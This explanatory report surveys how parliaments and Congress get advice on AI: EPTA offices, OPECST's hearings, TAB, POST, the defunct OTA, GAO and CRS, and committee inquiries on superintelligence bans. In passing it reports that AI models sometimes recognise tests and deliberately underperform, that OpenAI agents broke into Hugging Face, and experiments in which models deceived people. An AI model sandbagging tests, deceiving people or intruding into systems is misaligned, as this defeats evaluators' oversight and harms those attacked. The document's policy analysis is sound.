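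Only 14 of EPTA's members have full status. To qualify, an office must operate in Europe, serve the parliament, and have its own budget and secretariat. EPTA's *Full Members* does not list Denmark, although the Danish board was once the best-known technology assessment office in Europe. EPTA now puts it in a second group with Japan, South Korea and the United States.

In November 2011, a new government seeking budget savings left the Danish board's grant out of its budget proposal for 2012. The grant was roughly 10 million kroner a year, a tiny sum for a national budget. Parliament then repealed the law governing the board, which became a private foundation in June 2012 and has had to find paid projects since. The board was probably easy to cut because its money came through the science ministry and its best-known work was for the general public. Few members of parliament had written or requested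 its reports, so few had a personal reason to defend it.

Offices that belong to a parliament can also be closed. The US Congress stopped funding its Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, even though that office was the model for most of the European ones, and the Flemish Parliament closed its own technology assessment institute at the end of 2012.

### What the French office told its members about AI

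OPECST has done the most relevant work on advanced AI. The bureaus of both chambers jointly requested a study in connection with the office's 40th anniversary in July 2023, which was a rare procedure, according to OPECST's *Examen du rapport « ChatGPT, et après ? »* (2024). Three rapporteurs wrote it: Alexandre Sabatou, a deputy from the far-right National Rally, and two senators, the Socialist Corinne Narassiguin and the conservative Patrick Chaize. The researchers they interviewed disagreed sharply. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, expected developers to eventually hit an obstacle that would slow progress. Yoshua Bengio thought artificial general intelligence could arrive very soon.

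OPECST's *ChatGPT, et après ?*, published in November 2024, compares nearly 20 countries' AI strategies and about ten projects for governing AI worldwide. It makes 18 recommendations, including five for the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025. Sabatou later said the reasoning behind the report was that politicians should legislate on AI's consequences, even if that means restricting its use. This is close to the British government's preference for regulating AI at the point of use, and very different from banning its development.

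By 2026 the rapporteurs wanted an update, so they invited researchers, business groups, officials and one AI safety organisation to the hearing on 2 April. Sabatou began by asking whether progress would reach a limit, and nobody gave a confident answer. Jean-Frédéric Gerbeau, of the national computing research institute Inria, said that in a year AI had gone from the level of a mathematics student to that of a researcher. Some of his colleagues could now get proofs in a few hours that would have taken them weeks. Laurent Simon, a professor in Bordeaux, said that nobody in 2018 could have predicted today's AI, and advised the members to be humble about forecasts.

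Arthur Grimonpont spoke for the Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), a French nonprofit. He told the members that the best models could sometimes recognise a test and deliberately do badly at it. He asked for strict enforcement of existing European law, safety conditions on public investment in AI, and a binding international agreement to prohibit AI uses and capabilities that pose unacceptable risks to other countries. He wanted the agreement to follow the example of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

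Narassiguin said that existential risks remained very present, but that people had set them aside to focus on more immediate ones. The chairman, Senator Stéphane Piednoir, was convinced that nobody could stop AI and thought it unrealistic to try to go beyond guardrails, for instance on personal data and copyright.

Four weeks later the office unanimously adopted seven recommendations, which appear in OPECST's *Compte rendu n° 223* (2026):

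- support research by universities and companies, and put start-ups in touch with customers
- fund a wide variety of basic research
- develop "frugal" AI that needs less computing power
- measure AI's effect on the climate better
- train employees and students
- get companies to act on staff who use AI tools without permission
- strictly apply existing French and European rules

The recommendations include enforcement, the first of Grimonpont's requests, but not his treaty, which the members did not discuss before they voted. Most of the recommendations would help French companies use AI or catch up with American ones. A deputy would learn very little from them about whether anyone could control a much more capable system.

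Sabatou's summary for his colleagues also left out some of the evidence, including what Gerbeau had said about mathematics. He described the "reasoning" of the newest models as an illusion of mathematical reasoning, but acknowledged that it made their answers much more reliable. The published report includes the full testimony, but members who relied on the summary would have formed a different picture of how fast AI was advancing.

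### What the other offices have published

TAB's studies are narrower. TAB (2026) lists eight large projects and six shorter studies that it finished in 2024 and 2025, along with 18 briefs of about ten pages on emerging trends. One of the shorter studies was on deepfakes. The researchers examined how faked images and recordings change public trust and legal certainty, and which rules could limit abuse without blocking innovation. They concluded that deepfakes do harm in many areas but can be useful in teaching and entertainment. They also looked for gaps in the law and set out possible responses by engineers, the state and civil society. TAB presented the study to the research committee in December 2025.

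Another study, the one on the committee's agenda in March 2026, examined software that analyses data about public employees. It found that such software could help with planning and staff development. The researchers wanted transparent criteria, early involvement of staff councils and strict ethical limits, partly because the software can discriminate.

A larger project is more closely related to the ban bills. It covers the security risks of combining biotechnology and AI, and how research rules, regulation and international cooperation could prevent the spread of biological weapons. Helping to design such weapons is one of the precursor characteristics that the American bill would prohibit. EPTA now lists a policy brief from the project, and members of Congress could start with it to learn how serious the threat is.

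Austria's parliament gets its advice from the Institute of Technology Assessment (ITA) at the national academy of sciences. ITA works with the Karlsruhe institute that runs TAB. Its researchers monitor new developments and report to parliament regularly, most recently in *Foresight und Technikfolgenabschätzung* (Fischer, Frey and colleagues, 2026). ITA's six-page brief *KI-Agenten* (May 2025) explains that AI agents can use tools, make plans and pursue goals without close human supervision. OpenAI's agents did this when they broke into Hugging Face 14 months later. The brief could not have prevented the break-in, but it would have helped Austrian MPs who had read it understand the news more quickly.

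TAB also wrote a short brief on AI that operates software by itself, and its full study of AI agents is among the 12 that the Bundestag committee approved in June 2026. The committee approved the study about three weeks before OpenAI's agents escaped, but legislators may have to wait until late 2027 for its findings.

POST has concentrated on explaining AI and on particular uses of it. It published a general explainer in December 2023 and two briefings on AI in mental health care in January 2025, one on how services could use it and the other on ethics and regulation. The Rathenau Institute examined the risks of generative AI in 2023 at the request of the Dutch interior ministry. TA-SWISS published a study in 2020 of AI in work, education, consumption, the media and public administration. In 2022, the Spanish office chose AI in health care as one of its first subjects.

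EPTA's members also wrote a joint report on AI and democracy for their 2024 conference in Oslo. It covers AI's effects on elections and public debate, its use by parliaments and public bodies, and ways of keeping it under democratic control. TAB wrote the German chapter and gave the Bundestag a German version of the summary. The network's topic the following year was energy.

### Why nobody has assessed a ban

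Superintelligence is not among the studies TAB finished in 2024 and 2025 or those approved for 2026 and 2027, though TAB has written about subjects as varied as AI in football and a floating spaceport in the North Sea. EPTA's lists of its members' newest projects contain nothing on superintelligence either. The closest any of these offices has come to the subject is probably the French hearing, where a witness proposed prohibiting some capabilities and the chairman briefly rejected the idea.

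One possible reason is that superintelligence does not exist, so an assessor might feel that there is nothing to assess. But in January 2025 TAB published a study of nuclear fusion power stations, which do not exist either. The researchers asked how realistic the hopes for them were and listed what scientists and engineers had yet to work out, including suitable materials and the cost. They concluded that no significant contribution to Germany's climate targets was in sight. A similar study of superintelligence could set out what would have to be true for the danger to be real, which of those things researchers can test now, and how the police or a court would recognise an illegal system.

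Superintelligence would be harder to study than fusion because AI researchers disagree about what it means, whereas physicists broadly agree on what a fusion power station would have to do. Much of the physicists' work is also public, while a technology assessment office has no power to demand evidence from AI companies. POST could interview the staff of the AI Security Institute, but it would not automatically see their unpublished test results.

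The way parliaments choose topics may matter more. Subjects such as AI in schools or hospitals already have a committee that wants an answer, but no committee is responsible for the risk that humanity loses control of AI. A proposal to study a ban could also look like an attempt to help one side, which makes agreement among the German parties less likely. POST has more freedom because its staff can choose a subject and its briefings set out evidence and arguments without recommending a policy.

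### How long the answer takes

Most offices offer both slow and fast products. METR estimates that AI time horizons double every 3.6 months, which gives a rough idea of how much AI can change while members wait for advice.

| Work | Time taken | Growth in AI time horizons over that period |
|---|---|---|
| OPECST's recommendations after its 2026 hearing | 4 weeks | 1.2-fold |
| A POSTnote by an intern | About 3 months | 1.8-fold |
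| OPECST's 2024 report on AI | About 16 months | 22-fold |
| The last of the studies TAB began planning in 2026 | About 18 months | 32-fold |

In April 2026, about 17 months after the 2024 report was published, Narassiguin told her colleagues that parts of it were already obsolete. The report had taken about 16 months to produce. She and Sabatou sensibly tried to update it with a single morning of testimony, but she and one of the scientific advisers both admitted that this was not enough time.

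Even three months can be too long to wait for a briefing. If a POST fellow had started work on the day Alex Sobel introduced his ban bill, the briefing would have been ready more than three weeks after the planned second reading. Parliament would do better to have a briefing ready before anyone introduces a bill, and to update that briefing every few months. Updating four pages that often takes little work, but it would be close to impossible with a report of several hundred pages.

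Elections also delay reports. Germany held an early election in February 2025, and the rapporteurs who accept TAB's reports did not resume their monthly meetings until September. The researchers kept working, but finished reports had to wait. POST does not need a committee's consent to publish, so an election should delay its reports less.

Since 2024, TAB has been testing whether generative AI can help its staff search for and organise material, and in 2025 it published rules for using such tools. This might speed up the research, but it would not shorten the months spent collecting proposals, negotiating over them and waiting for outside experts.

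### Independence or ownership

Legislators are more likely to understand and defend a report they write themselves, but they can also block its publication. On the morning that OPECST adopted its AI recommendations, it considered a four-page note on acetamiprid, an insecticide that France has banned and the rest of the European Union allows. The rapporteurs, National Rally deputy Emeric Salmon and Socialist senator Michaël Weber, had drawn on about 80 scientific studies and agreed on four recommendations despite what Weber called the "gulf" between them.

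Some of their colleagues feared that people would use the note for political purposes, because France was in the middle of a fight over whether to allow this kind of insecticide again. Piednoir complained that the note's main text did not give the doses at which researchers had found the chemical, and that the rapporteurs had not heard from the European food safety agency. Weber replied that the figures were in the references and accused colleagues of stalling. The vote was six to six, so the note failed and the office cancelled that afternoon's press conference.

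Piednoir's point about doses was good, and a scientific reviewer might well have raised it. But a reviewer would have asked for changes, whereas the members voted, with their views on farming in the background. A note on banning superintelligence could be treated the same way, particularly when members would need it most, while a bill was before parliament.

TAB's researchers are further from politics, since they work for a research institute rather than a party or a minister. They could tell the Bundestag that fusion was unlikely to help with the climate targets, although many German politicians were enthusiastic about it. The need for consensus is still a risk, because a party that disliked a study's findings could try to delay its acceptance. But once every party has accepted a report, none can easily dismiss it as propaganda.

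POST probably has the best arrangement for a subject as divisive as a ban. Its staff choose what to say, outsiders check the facts, and the board gives parliamentarians some influence without a veto over each briefing. Its weakness is that members have little stake in the result, so an MP can ignore a POSTnote much more easily than a report she spent a year on.

The same problem affects funding. To close OPECST, French members would have to abolish their own committee, and they have kept it for more than 40 years. TAB depends on the renewal of a contract, but all the parties help choose its work and so have some reason to keep it. The Norwegian, Dutch and Swiss offices rely mainly on public grants and are free to say things that politicians would prefer not to hear. Denmark's board had the same freedom, but it had too little support in parliament to keep its funding when the government needed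 10 million kroner.

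## How the US Congress lost its technology office and what replaced it

For more than 20 years the US Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), the model for most of the European offices. It closed on 29 September 1995 because Congress had stopped funding it, according to its own publication, *The OTA Legacy*. Two larger agencies have since taken over some of its work.

### Why Congress wanted its own experts

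In the 1960s most of the scientists who advised Congress worked for the executive branch or hoped for its funding. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees relied on the same scientists who had conceived a programme and would spend the money if Congress approved it. Members have a similar problem today when they rely on AI companies for advice about AI.

The Technology Assessment Act of 1972 created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to tell Congress early about a technology's likely benefits and harms. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites Peter Blair, who wrote a history of the office, as saying that many people saw it as part of Congress's effort to win back authority from President Richard Nixon.

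Six senators and six representatives governed the office, with three from each party in each chamber. The director sat with them but had no vote, and the chair alternated between the House and the Senate. If everyone attended, a majority required seven votes, so neither party could win a vote alone. A majority could also subpoena witnesses and documents. Federal agencies had to give OTA any information it asked for, but the law barred OTA from running its own laboratories or test facilities.

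### From a request to a report

A committee chair could request a study, either independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The board could also order a study, and the director could start one after consulting the board. Anyone else in Congress had to persuade one of them to act.

Staff then worked out what to study, with help from contractors and a panel of outsiders. They gathered evidence, wrote a draft and sent it to expert reviewers. The published report set out the options without recommending any. This suited members who wanted to make up their own minds and gave the losing side of an argument less reason to attack the office.

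A full assessment usually took 18 months or longer. Meanwhile, staff could brief members, testify at hearings or write shorter papers.

OTA's budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. Congress capped the permanent staff at 143 in OTA's last decade, though contractors brought the total to about 200. OTA produced about 750 publications, or roughly 34 a year. At that rate, the 1995 budget comes to a little over $600,000 per publication, but a full assessment would have cost much more than a background paper.

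### The missile defence paper

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. About a year later OTA published a background paper on the plan by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became defence secretary. Carter concluded that a perfect or near-perfect shield was too unlikely to base national policy on.

Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory questioned the paper's accuracy. OTA's director, John Gibbons, asked three analysts to review it, and they advised him not to withdraw it. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, objected that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence. Heritage also accused OTA staff of trying to discredit Reagan's plan and of disclosing sensitive information, but praised the office's quality controls.

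The paper's clearest influence was on OTA's reputation. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms, a Republican, cited the dispute and called the office's work on missile defence "pernicious and distorted". According to a 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, Republicans still opposed reviving OTA mainly because they believed it had been biased.

The government dropped Reagan's plan in 1993 without building the shield. Carter was therefore right on the main point, but this did little to win back the office's critics.

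### Why Congress stopped paying for it

Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to shrink the government, and they wanted to start with Congress's own spending. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, an essay written during the fight over the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), quotes Senate Republicans as saying that the Congressional Research Service could probably pick up many of OTA's duties. Representative Ron Packard, who chaired the House subcommittee on Congress's budget, admitted that OTA employed "good, solid professionals" but thought they duplicated the work of other agencies.

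Even OTA's supporters complained that it was slow. Robert Walker, a former Republican chairman of the House science committee, said its reports too often came well after Congress had made its decisions. Complaints came from both parties. In 1979 Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, passed on colleagues' claims that most of the studies were gathering dust in a warehouse.

Senator Daniel Inouye, a Democrat, answered the charge that OTA duplicated other agencies' work by pointing out that the General Accounting Office, as it was then called, employed auditors and accountants rather than scientists, and that the Congressional Research Service was busy with members' requests. Both agencies were also likely to face cuts. Representative Amo Houghton, a Republican, proposed moving OTA's work into the Research Service, with a budget of $15 million instead of $22 million and 50 fewer jobs. Senate appropriators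 feared that the merger would harm the Research Service, and the final law closed OTA.

The complaint about slowness was fair, but the complaint about duplication looks weak now, because Congress later spent years building up similar work elsewhere. It first turned to the National Academies, the private body of eminent scientists that it chartered in 1863. Congress requested 59 reports from the Academies in 1997 and 1998, compared with about 22 in a normal two-year Congress, but requests soon fell back. The Academies were no faster than OTA, since their studies took 18 months on average and agreeing a contract often took another six to nine months.

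### What the Congressional Research Service does

The Congressional Research Service (CRS), part of the Library of Congress, had about 600 staff in 2020, including some 320 analysts and lawyers. Members and their staff can ask it a question and get a confidential answer within hours, days or weeks. It also publishes papers for everyone in Congress. On 28 August 2026, for example, it released *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms*, a short paper on whether the government should own stakes in AI companies.

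CRS is therefore fast enough for a bill like the superintelligence ban, but it has no mandate to do full technology assessments. In 1999 it moved many of its science specialists into teams on subjects such as energy and health. Blair thought this weakened its coverage of science policy, while CRS managers thought it made their analysis more complete.

The number of bills is also a problem. In May 2026 CRS had 12 people to summarise the more than 14,000 bills introduced in that Congress, according to FedScoop's *Acting Librarian of Congress seeks funding boost for enterprise AI platform*. CRS director Karen Donfried told a House committee in June that CRS had tried six AI models on about 1,000 bills over two years, and that less than 3% of the results met its standards (FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI*). Newer models may well do better. Donfried said most of the backlog was bills that never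 reach the floor, so members could wait a long time for an official summary of the ban bill.

### The auditors' technology team

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), formerly the General Accounting Office, mainly audits federal programmes. It did its first technology assessment in 2002, on using biometrics such as fingerprints for border security. GAO combined its usual audit methods with two meetings attended by a total of 35 outside experts. Congress had asked for results by mid-June, but the report came out in November.

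In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a larger Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team. GAO planned to expand the team from 49 staff to between 100 and 140. The team's engineers, chemists, biologists and other specialists work alongside policy analysts.

The reorganisation increased GAO's output. GAO published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year. By March 2025 the new team had published 32 of its own, or about five a year, according to GAO. It had also produced 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 alone it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations. A member who needs an answer within a month is more likely to get it from a consultation than from an assessment.

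GAO published a general assessment of AI in 2018 and one on AI in drug development in 2019. In April 2025 it reported on generative AI's effects on people and the environment. It has since designed a method for judging how well the United States is competing in AI, according to ExecutiveGov. Analysts choose the outcomes that matter, pick indicators, examine the data and then develop policy options. This could help a member of Congress judge whether a ban would cause the country to lose its lead, but it would not help much in judging whether anyone could control a superintelligence.

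Critics have doubted that an auditing agency could replace OTA. The American Action Forum, a conservative policy group, complained that GAO's reports offered few policy options, though GAO now describes such options as a standard part of its assessments. A 2018 *Washington Post* editorial pointed to GAO's culture of audits and investigations. That culture would help GAO check whether a federal testing institute was doing its job, but would help less in judging a technology that nobody has built.

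### The 2019 study

In 2018 Congress ordered a study of whether it needed a separate science and technology adviser. The National Academy of Public Administration (NAPA), an independent body that advises on how government works, published its findings in October 2019. NAPA thought Congress needed both more expertise and more people able to use it. Committee staff numbers fell by 38% between 1981 and 2015. Congress held 63% fewer hearings in 2015–16 than in 1979–80, and members' offices spent more of their time answering constituents. Congressional staff also wanted a standing list of experts to call, according to the American Institute of Physics.

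NAPA considered strengthening the existing agencies, creating a new one, or strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office. It recommended the last option. GAO would do more assessments and CRS would give more quick advice. A new congressional science and technology adviser would help committees recruit specialists and watch for developments that Congress might soon have to deal with.

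NAPA did not evaluate reviving OTA itself. Michael McCord, a member of its panel, explained that Congress had chosen not to revive OTA for 25 years, so a revived office might not keep its support. The warning is sensible but rather circular, because Congress had asked whether it needed an office and part of the answer was that it did not seem to want one.

Two advocacy groups, the Lincoln Network and Demand Progress, welcomed NAPA's attention to how much advice Congress could absorb. But they questioned whether GAO's auditors could adapt to studying ethical questions and distant risks, and they wanted more detail on how the new adviser would choose topics.

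### Attempts to bring OTA back

Congress never repealed the 1972 Act, so it could reopen OTA by funding it and appointing a board. Members have made many attempts to do so, including these.

| Year | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Rush Holt's bill for $20 million a year | Stalled in committee with 87 cosponsors |
| 2007 | Chuck Hagel's energy bill, with $25 million a year for OTA | Stalled in committee |
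| 2011 and 2014 | Holt's amendments for $2.5 million | Rejected |
| 2016 | Mark Takano's amendment for $2.5 million | Rejected by the House, 179 to 223 |
| 2017 and 2018 | Two more amendments from Takano | Rejected |
| 2019 | $6 million in the House Appropriations Committee's bill | Left out of the final law |

These sums were small, but a small budget can be enough to reopen a defunded body. In 1995, Congress also stopped funding the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on how federal agencies operate. It reopened the conference in 2009 with $1.5 million.

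In September 2019 Takano, a Democrat, and Senator Thom Tillis, a Republican, introduced nearly identical bills to reform and rename OTA. The bills would have let any member request a study, and let staff share preliminary findings and brief members without waiting for the board. These changes would have addressed much of the complaint that OTA was slow, but by April 2020 neither bill had got past referral to a committee.

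Some conservatives still doubt that the old model worked or that it suits Congress now, according to the R Street Institute's *Rebuilding a technology assessment office in Congress*. Supporters now treat setting up a new office as a political problem as much as a design problem. *Building a Modern Congressional Technology Assessment Office* (2024), published by Harvard's Ash Center, has chapters on building political support and on how to organise the office.

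### Budget cuts and leadership fights

In June 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting roughly half the funding of GAO, one of the agencies that replaced OTA, which would have left it with $415.4 million (Bloomberg Government, *Deep Cuts to GAO Proposed in House Legislative Spending Measure*, 2025). Senators refused, and GAO kept its $811.9 million.

For fiscal year 2027, GAO asked for $860.1 million, but the House Appropriations Committee approved only $611.9 million, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS) report *Legislative Branch* (2026). Even the full request would pay for 10.2% fewer staff than GAO had at the end of fiscal year 2024. In August the Senate voted 89 to 4 to advance a stopgap bill that would hold spending at 2026 levels until 11 December, according to Legis1. CRS is in less danger, since it received $136.1 million for 2026 and the House committee approved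 a small increase.

GAO has had only an acting head since Gene Dodaro retired at the end of 2025. Trump nominated Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House budget office, for the 15-year post. GAO has repeatedly found the budget office's spending freezes unlawful, according to WFTV's *Trump's pick to lead watchdog says he's no 'stooge'*. A ten-member commission is supposed to recommend at least three candidates to the president, but it never met. Ueland promised senators he would be nonpartisan.

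On 1 December 2026 a Senate committee approved Ueland's nomination to lead GAO by 8 votes to 7, along party lines. Hawley and Blumenthal, who wrote the AI testing bill together, voted on opposite sides. The day before, 540 former GAO employees had warned that if one party saw the agency's leadership as partisan, "even the strongest evidence becomes easy to dismiss", according to FedScoop's *Senate panel advances Eric Ueland’s nomination to lead GAO in party-line vote*. OTA's experience suggests they are right to worry. The full Senate still has to vote, and Republicans want that done before they lose control of the chamber in January.

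A similar fight began at the Library of Congress in 2025, when Trump fired its head, Carla Hayden. Shira Perlmutter, who runs the Library's Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright, then lost her job a day after giving Congress a report on AI and copyright. An appeals court reinstated her, and the Supreme Court has for now refused to let Trump remove her, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*.

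In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would let Congress choose the Librarian of Congress, as Roll Call's *House votes to take over librarian of Congress appointment power* (2026) reported. That would give CRS more protection from presidents, but the bill would also give the president control over who runs the Copyright Office.

The ban bill's advisory board would not give Congress its own experts either, because it would serve the new AI department.

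### Could the old office have reported on the ban in time?

Sanders and Casar introduced the ban bill 102 days before the end of that Congress. If OTA had still existed and begun a full study that day, it would probably have finished around March 2028. For a report to be ready when the bill was introduced, someone would have had to request it by March 2025, seven months before the Future of Life Institute published its statement on superintelligence. Even Carter's missile defence paper, which was not a full assessment, appeared about 13 months after Reagan's speech.

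But the argument over missile defence lasted for years, so Carter's paper was still useful when it came out. Sanders plans to reintroduce the ban in 2027. If a committee chair had requested a study when the Future of Life Institute published its statement, OTA could have delivered it around April 2027, perhaps in time for hearings on the new bill. The study's chapters on legal definitions, inspections and earlier bans would still be useful by then, but the chapter on what AI models can do would need rewriting just before publication.

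If OTA had already had AI specialists on staff, they could have told members within weeks which existing models the ban on precursors might cover. CRS and GAO can also give quick advice like this, so speed alone is a weak reason to revive OTA.

OTA's legal powers are a better reason. It could have required CAISI, the federal testing institute, to hand over its results. With seven votes, OTA's board could also have subpoenaed the evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's published assessment. At least one member of each party would have had to agree, which would have made the demand harder to dismiss as partisan. The board could have kept trade secrets out of the published report. Congressional committees can already subpoena companies, but they need staff who know which test results to ask for.

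## Committees, fellowships and outside briefings

An MP who has to vote on an AI bill next month cannot wait a year and a half for a technology assessment. Hearings, temporary advisers and outside briefings are quicker, but the legislator often does not choose the expert or pay for the advice.

| Channel | Who chooses the expert | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| UK committee hearing | The committee | Usually the witness's employer |
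| US committee hearing | Mostly the chair, though the minority party picks some | Usually the witness's employer |
| Congressional fellowship | A programme selects the fellows, and an office then takes one | Scientific societies, foundations or companies |
| POST fellowship | POST and the fellow's sponsor | Usually a research council, learned society or charity |
| Campaign briefing | The campaign group | The group's donors |
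| Company briefing | The company | The company |

### How the human rights committee gathered its evidence

Select committees at Westminster can call witnesses on any subject within their remit, whether or not there is a bill. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has six MPs and six peers, invited anyone to send written evidence on AI by 5 September 2025. Members then decided whom to question in person, and a good submission could lead to an invitation, as it did for the campaign group Privacy International (*PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*).

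In early 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights questioned Google, Meta, Microsoft, three regulators and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to its *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The companies sent people who work on privacy, human rights and technology's effects on society. They were suitable witnesses on how a company handles personal data, but MPs would have needed to ask an engineer whether anyone could switch off a superintelligence.

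The Joint Committee on Human Rights also got that kind of evidence from Iulian Serban and Roman Yampolskiy, who work outside the big companies. Serban directs research and development at LawZero, an AI safety nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio founded. Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has long argued that people could not control a superintelligence. When he appeared in December 2025, the chair began by quoting Stephen Hawking's prediction that AI would supersede humans.

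The committee recommended a new AI law and a single regulator with power to keep dangerous systems off the market, despite hearing different views from regulators. They told the committee that they needed closer cooperation and more money, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. The privacy regulator did not think AI's challenges were "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The regulators had an obvious interest in keeping their own responsibilities, but their position also had merit. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warned that one body might not understand how hospitals and law firms use AI differently.

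### A ban that the press release left out

The committee published its report on 14 September 2026, with 20 recommendations and 39 conclusions. It wanted the law to classify AI systems by risk and to require approval before anyone could use those that seriously threaten human rights. Developers of powerful models would have to submit new ones to the AI Security Institute, which has relied on them to do so voluntarily.

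The committee also called for a ban on developing very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to escape human control. It gave artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence as examples, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). It is unclear whether members wanted to ban all AGI or only AGI that carries those risks. They left the details to a public consultation.

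The Joint Committee on Human Rights' press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), does not mention the proposed ban on very powerful systems. Its examples of what to ban are subliminal techniques and the misuse of profiling and biometric data. An MP who read only the release would not have learned that a committee of both Houses had endorsed a ban on superintelligence six days after Alex Sobel introduced his bill.

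The omission is odd because the release quotes Sobel as the committee's chair. He had been an ordinary member during the inquiry. Lord Alton, an independent peer, chaired hearings in October and February, and also the meeting on 9 September at which ten members were present and the committee agreed its report. So Sobel did not run the inquiry, though he attended some of the hearings. Another member, the Conservative MP Desmond Swayne, had signed the campaign statement of ControlAI, the group that drafted Sobel's bill, according to lgonza, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

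MPs may campaign on a subject and also sit on a committee that investigates it, and both men's views were public. A sceptic could still ask whether the committee would have reached the same conclusion without them. The transcripts and much of the written evidence are online, so anyone can at least see what members were told.

The government had until 14 November to reply. Privacy International said the deadline had passed with no commitments.

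The inquiry was quick by the standards of technology assessment, but it missed a lot. The last hearing was on 25 February, more than six months before the report came out. At the rate METR estimates, AI time horizons would have grown more than threefold in that time. No witness at the hearings could discuss the July incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee keeps up better by publishing a series of reports from one long inquiry. The first came out in November, and the committee has already asked for evidence on a global AI safety convention. ControlAI and the AI companies can both respond, and each can read the other's evidence.

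### Forums, task forces and letters in Congress

In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI, so he and three colleagues, one Democrat and two Republicans, held nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December. More than 150 people took part. Guests at the first included Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sam Altman, as well as union and civil rights leaders.

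The discussions were private. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that this let technology billionaires lobby senators behind closed doors. Schumer's office published written statements from participants, but a senator who missed a session could not read executives' answers to difficult questions. In May 2024 the four senators published a policy "roadmap" that called for at least $32 billion a year for civilian AI research and development.

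The House set up a task force on AI in February 2024, with 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats chosen by party leaders. The members consulted more than 100 experts and published 89 recommendations that December. Jay Obernolte, the Republican chair, has a master's degree in AI. Ted Lieu, the Democratic co-chair, studied computer science and signed a 2023 statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

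Congress's work in 2026 was more scattered. After the July incident, Senator Josh Hawley sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and asked for answers by 1 October. Bernie Sanders planned a briefing for members of both parties on AI's "extraordinary dangers", according to IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. A letter is quicker than an inquiry because one senator can send it without anyone's agreement. But a company can answer vaguely, and a senator needs technical staff to recognise when it has.

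### Technical staff on loan

Fellowships bring technical experts into legislative offices for about a year. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) started its congressional programme in 1973 with seven fellows. It now brings about 30 a year to Congress, most of them scientists with doctorates, and scientific societies pay for many of them. TechCongress places engineers and other technologists, mainly with money from foundations. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people who work on AI and biotechnology in congressional offices, government departments and think tanks.

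Fellows usually interview with several offices before agreeing on a placement. They then do much the same work as other staff, such as preparing hearing questions, meeting lobbyists and helping to draft bills. The office pays little or nothing for a specialist it could not otherwise afford to hire.

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding Horizon fellows who worked on AI. It had set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Critics feared that the fellows would direct Congress's attention towards distant catastrophes and away from present harms such as discrimination. They also worried about the funder's links to leading AI companies, which might benefit from rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

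Horizon replied that it did not screen applicants for belief in long-term risks, that its fellows held a range of views, and that its funders did not choose them or their placements. Two months later Politico reported that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were supporting a special AAAS group of six AI fellows in the Senate. AAAS also said that its funders had no say in who the fellows were or where they worked.

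These replies address the simplest worry, that a donor could place a particular person in a particular office. But a donor who pays only for AI fellows still influences which subjects Congress has experts on. Fellows may also want their next job at an organisation funded by the same donor, which could affect their advice even if nobody instructs them.

An office that turned the fellows away would probably rely more on lobbyists, who have a much more direct interest in the result. It would make more sense for Congress to pay for some fellows itself. Until it does, offices could tell visitors and colleagues who funds each fellow.

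British fellowships are shorter and further from party politics. Most fellows at the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) are doctoral students who spend about three months there, supported by a research council, learned society or charity. They usually write a briefing or help a committee, so their work reaches members of every party. But an MP cannot have a POST fellow in their own office to read amendments as they arrive.

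### Inside a ControlAI briefing

ControlAI has published accounts of how it persuades legislators. Its advisers knew nobody in Parliament when they began in late 2024. By February 2026 they had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 of them directly to members of the Commons, the Lords or the devolved legislatures (García Martínez, *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*).

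The advisers emailed members they had never met and kept writing until they got an answer. Many members accepted a briefing because they had nobody else to ask. García Martínez reports in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that about 80–85% of those she met were only "somewhat familiar" with AI. MPs typically had three to five staff, and some peers had none. One staff member thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, "and not even very good ones". A parliamentarian was sure that if a company's AI became too dangerous, its board would stop the work.

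A briefing lasts about 45 minutes. The adviser shows the member the 2023 statement on extinction risk, signed by leading scientists and the heads of AI companies. The adviser then explains that developers train a model on large amounts of data without programming each behaviour, and describes experiments in which models deceived people. Next, the adviser presents opinion polls, gives the member newspaper articles to take away, and asks them to sign ControlAI's own statement. At the end, the adviser asks for an introduction to a colleague.

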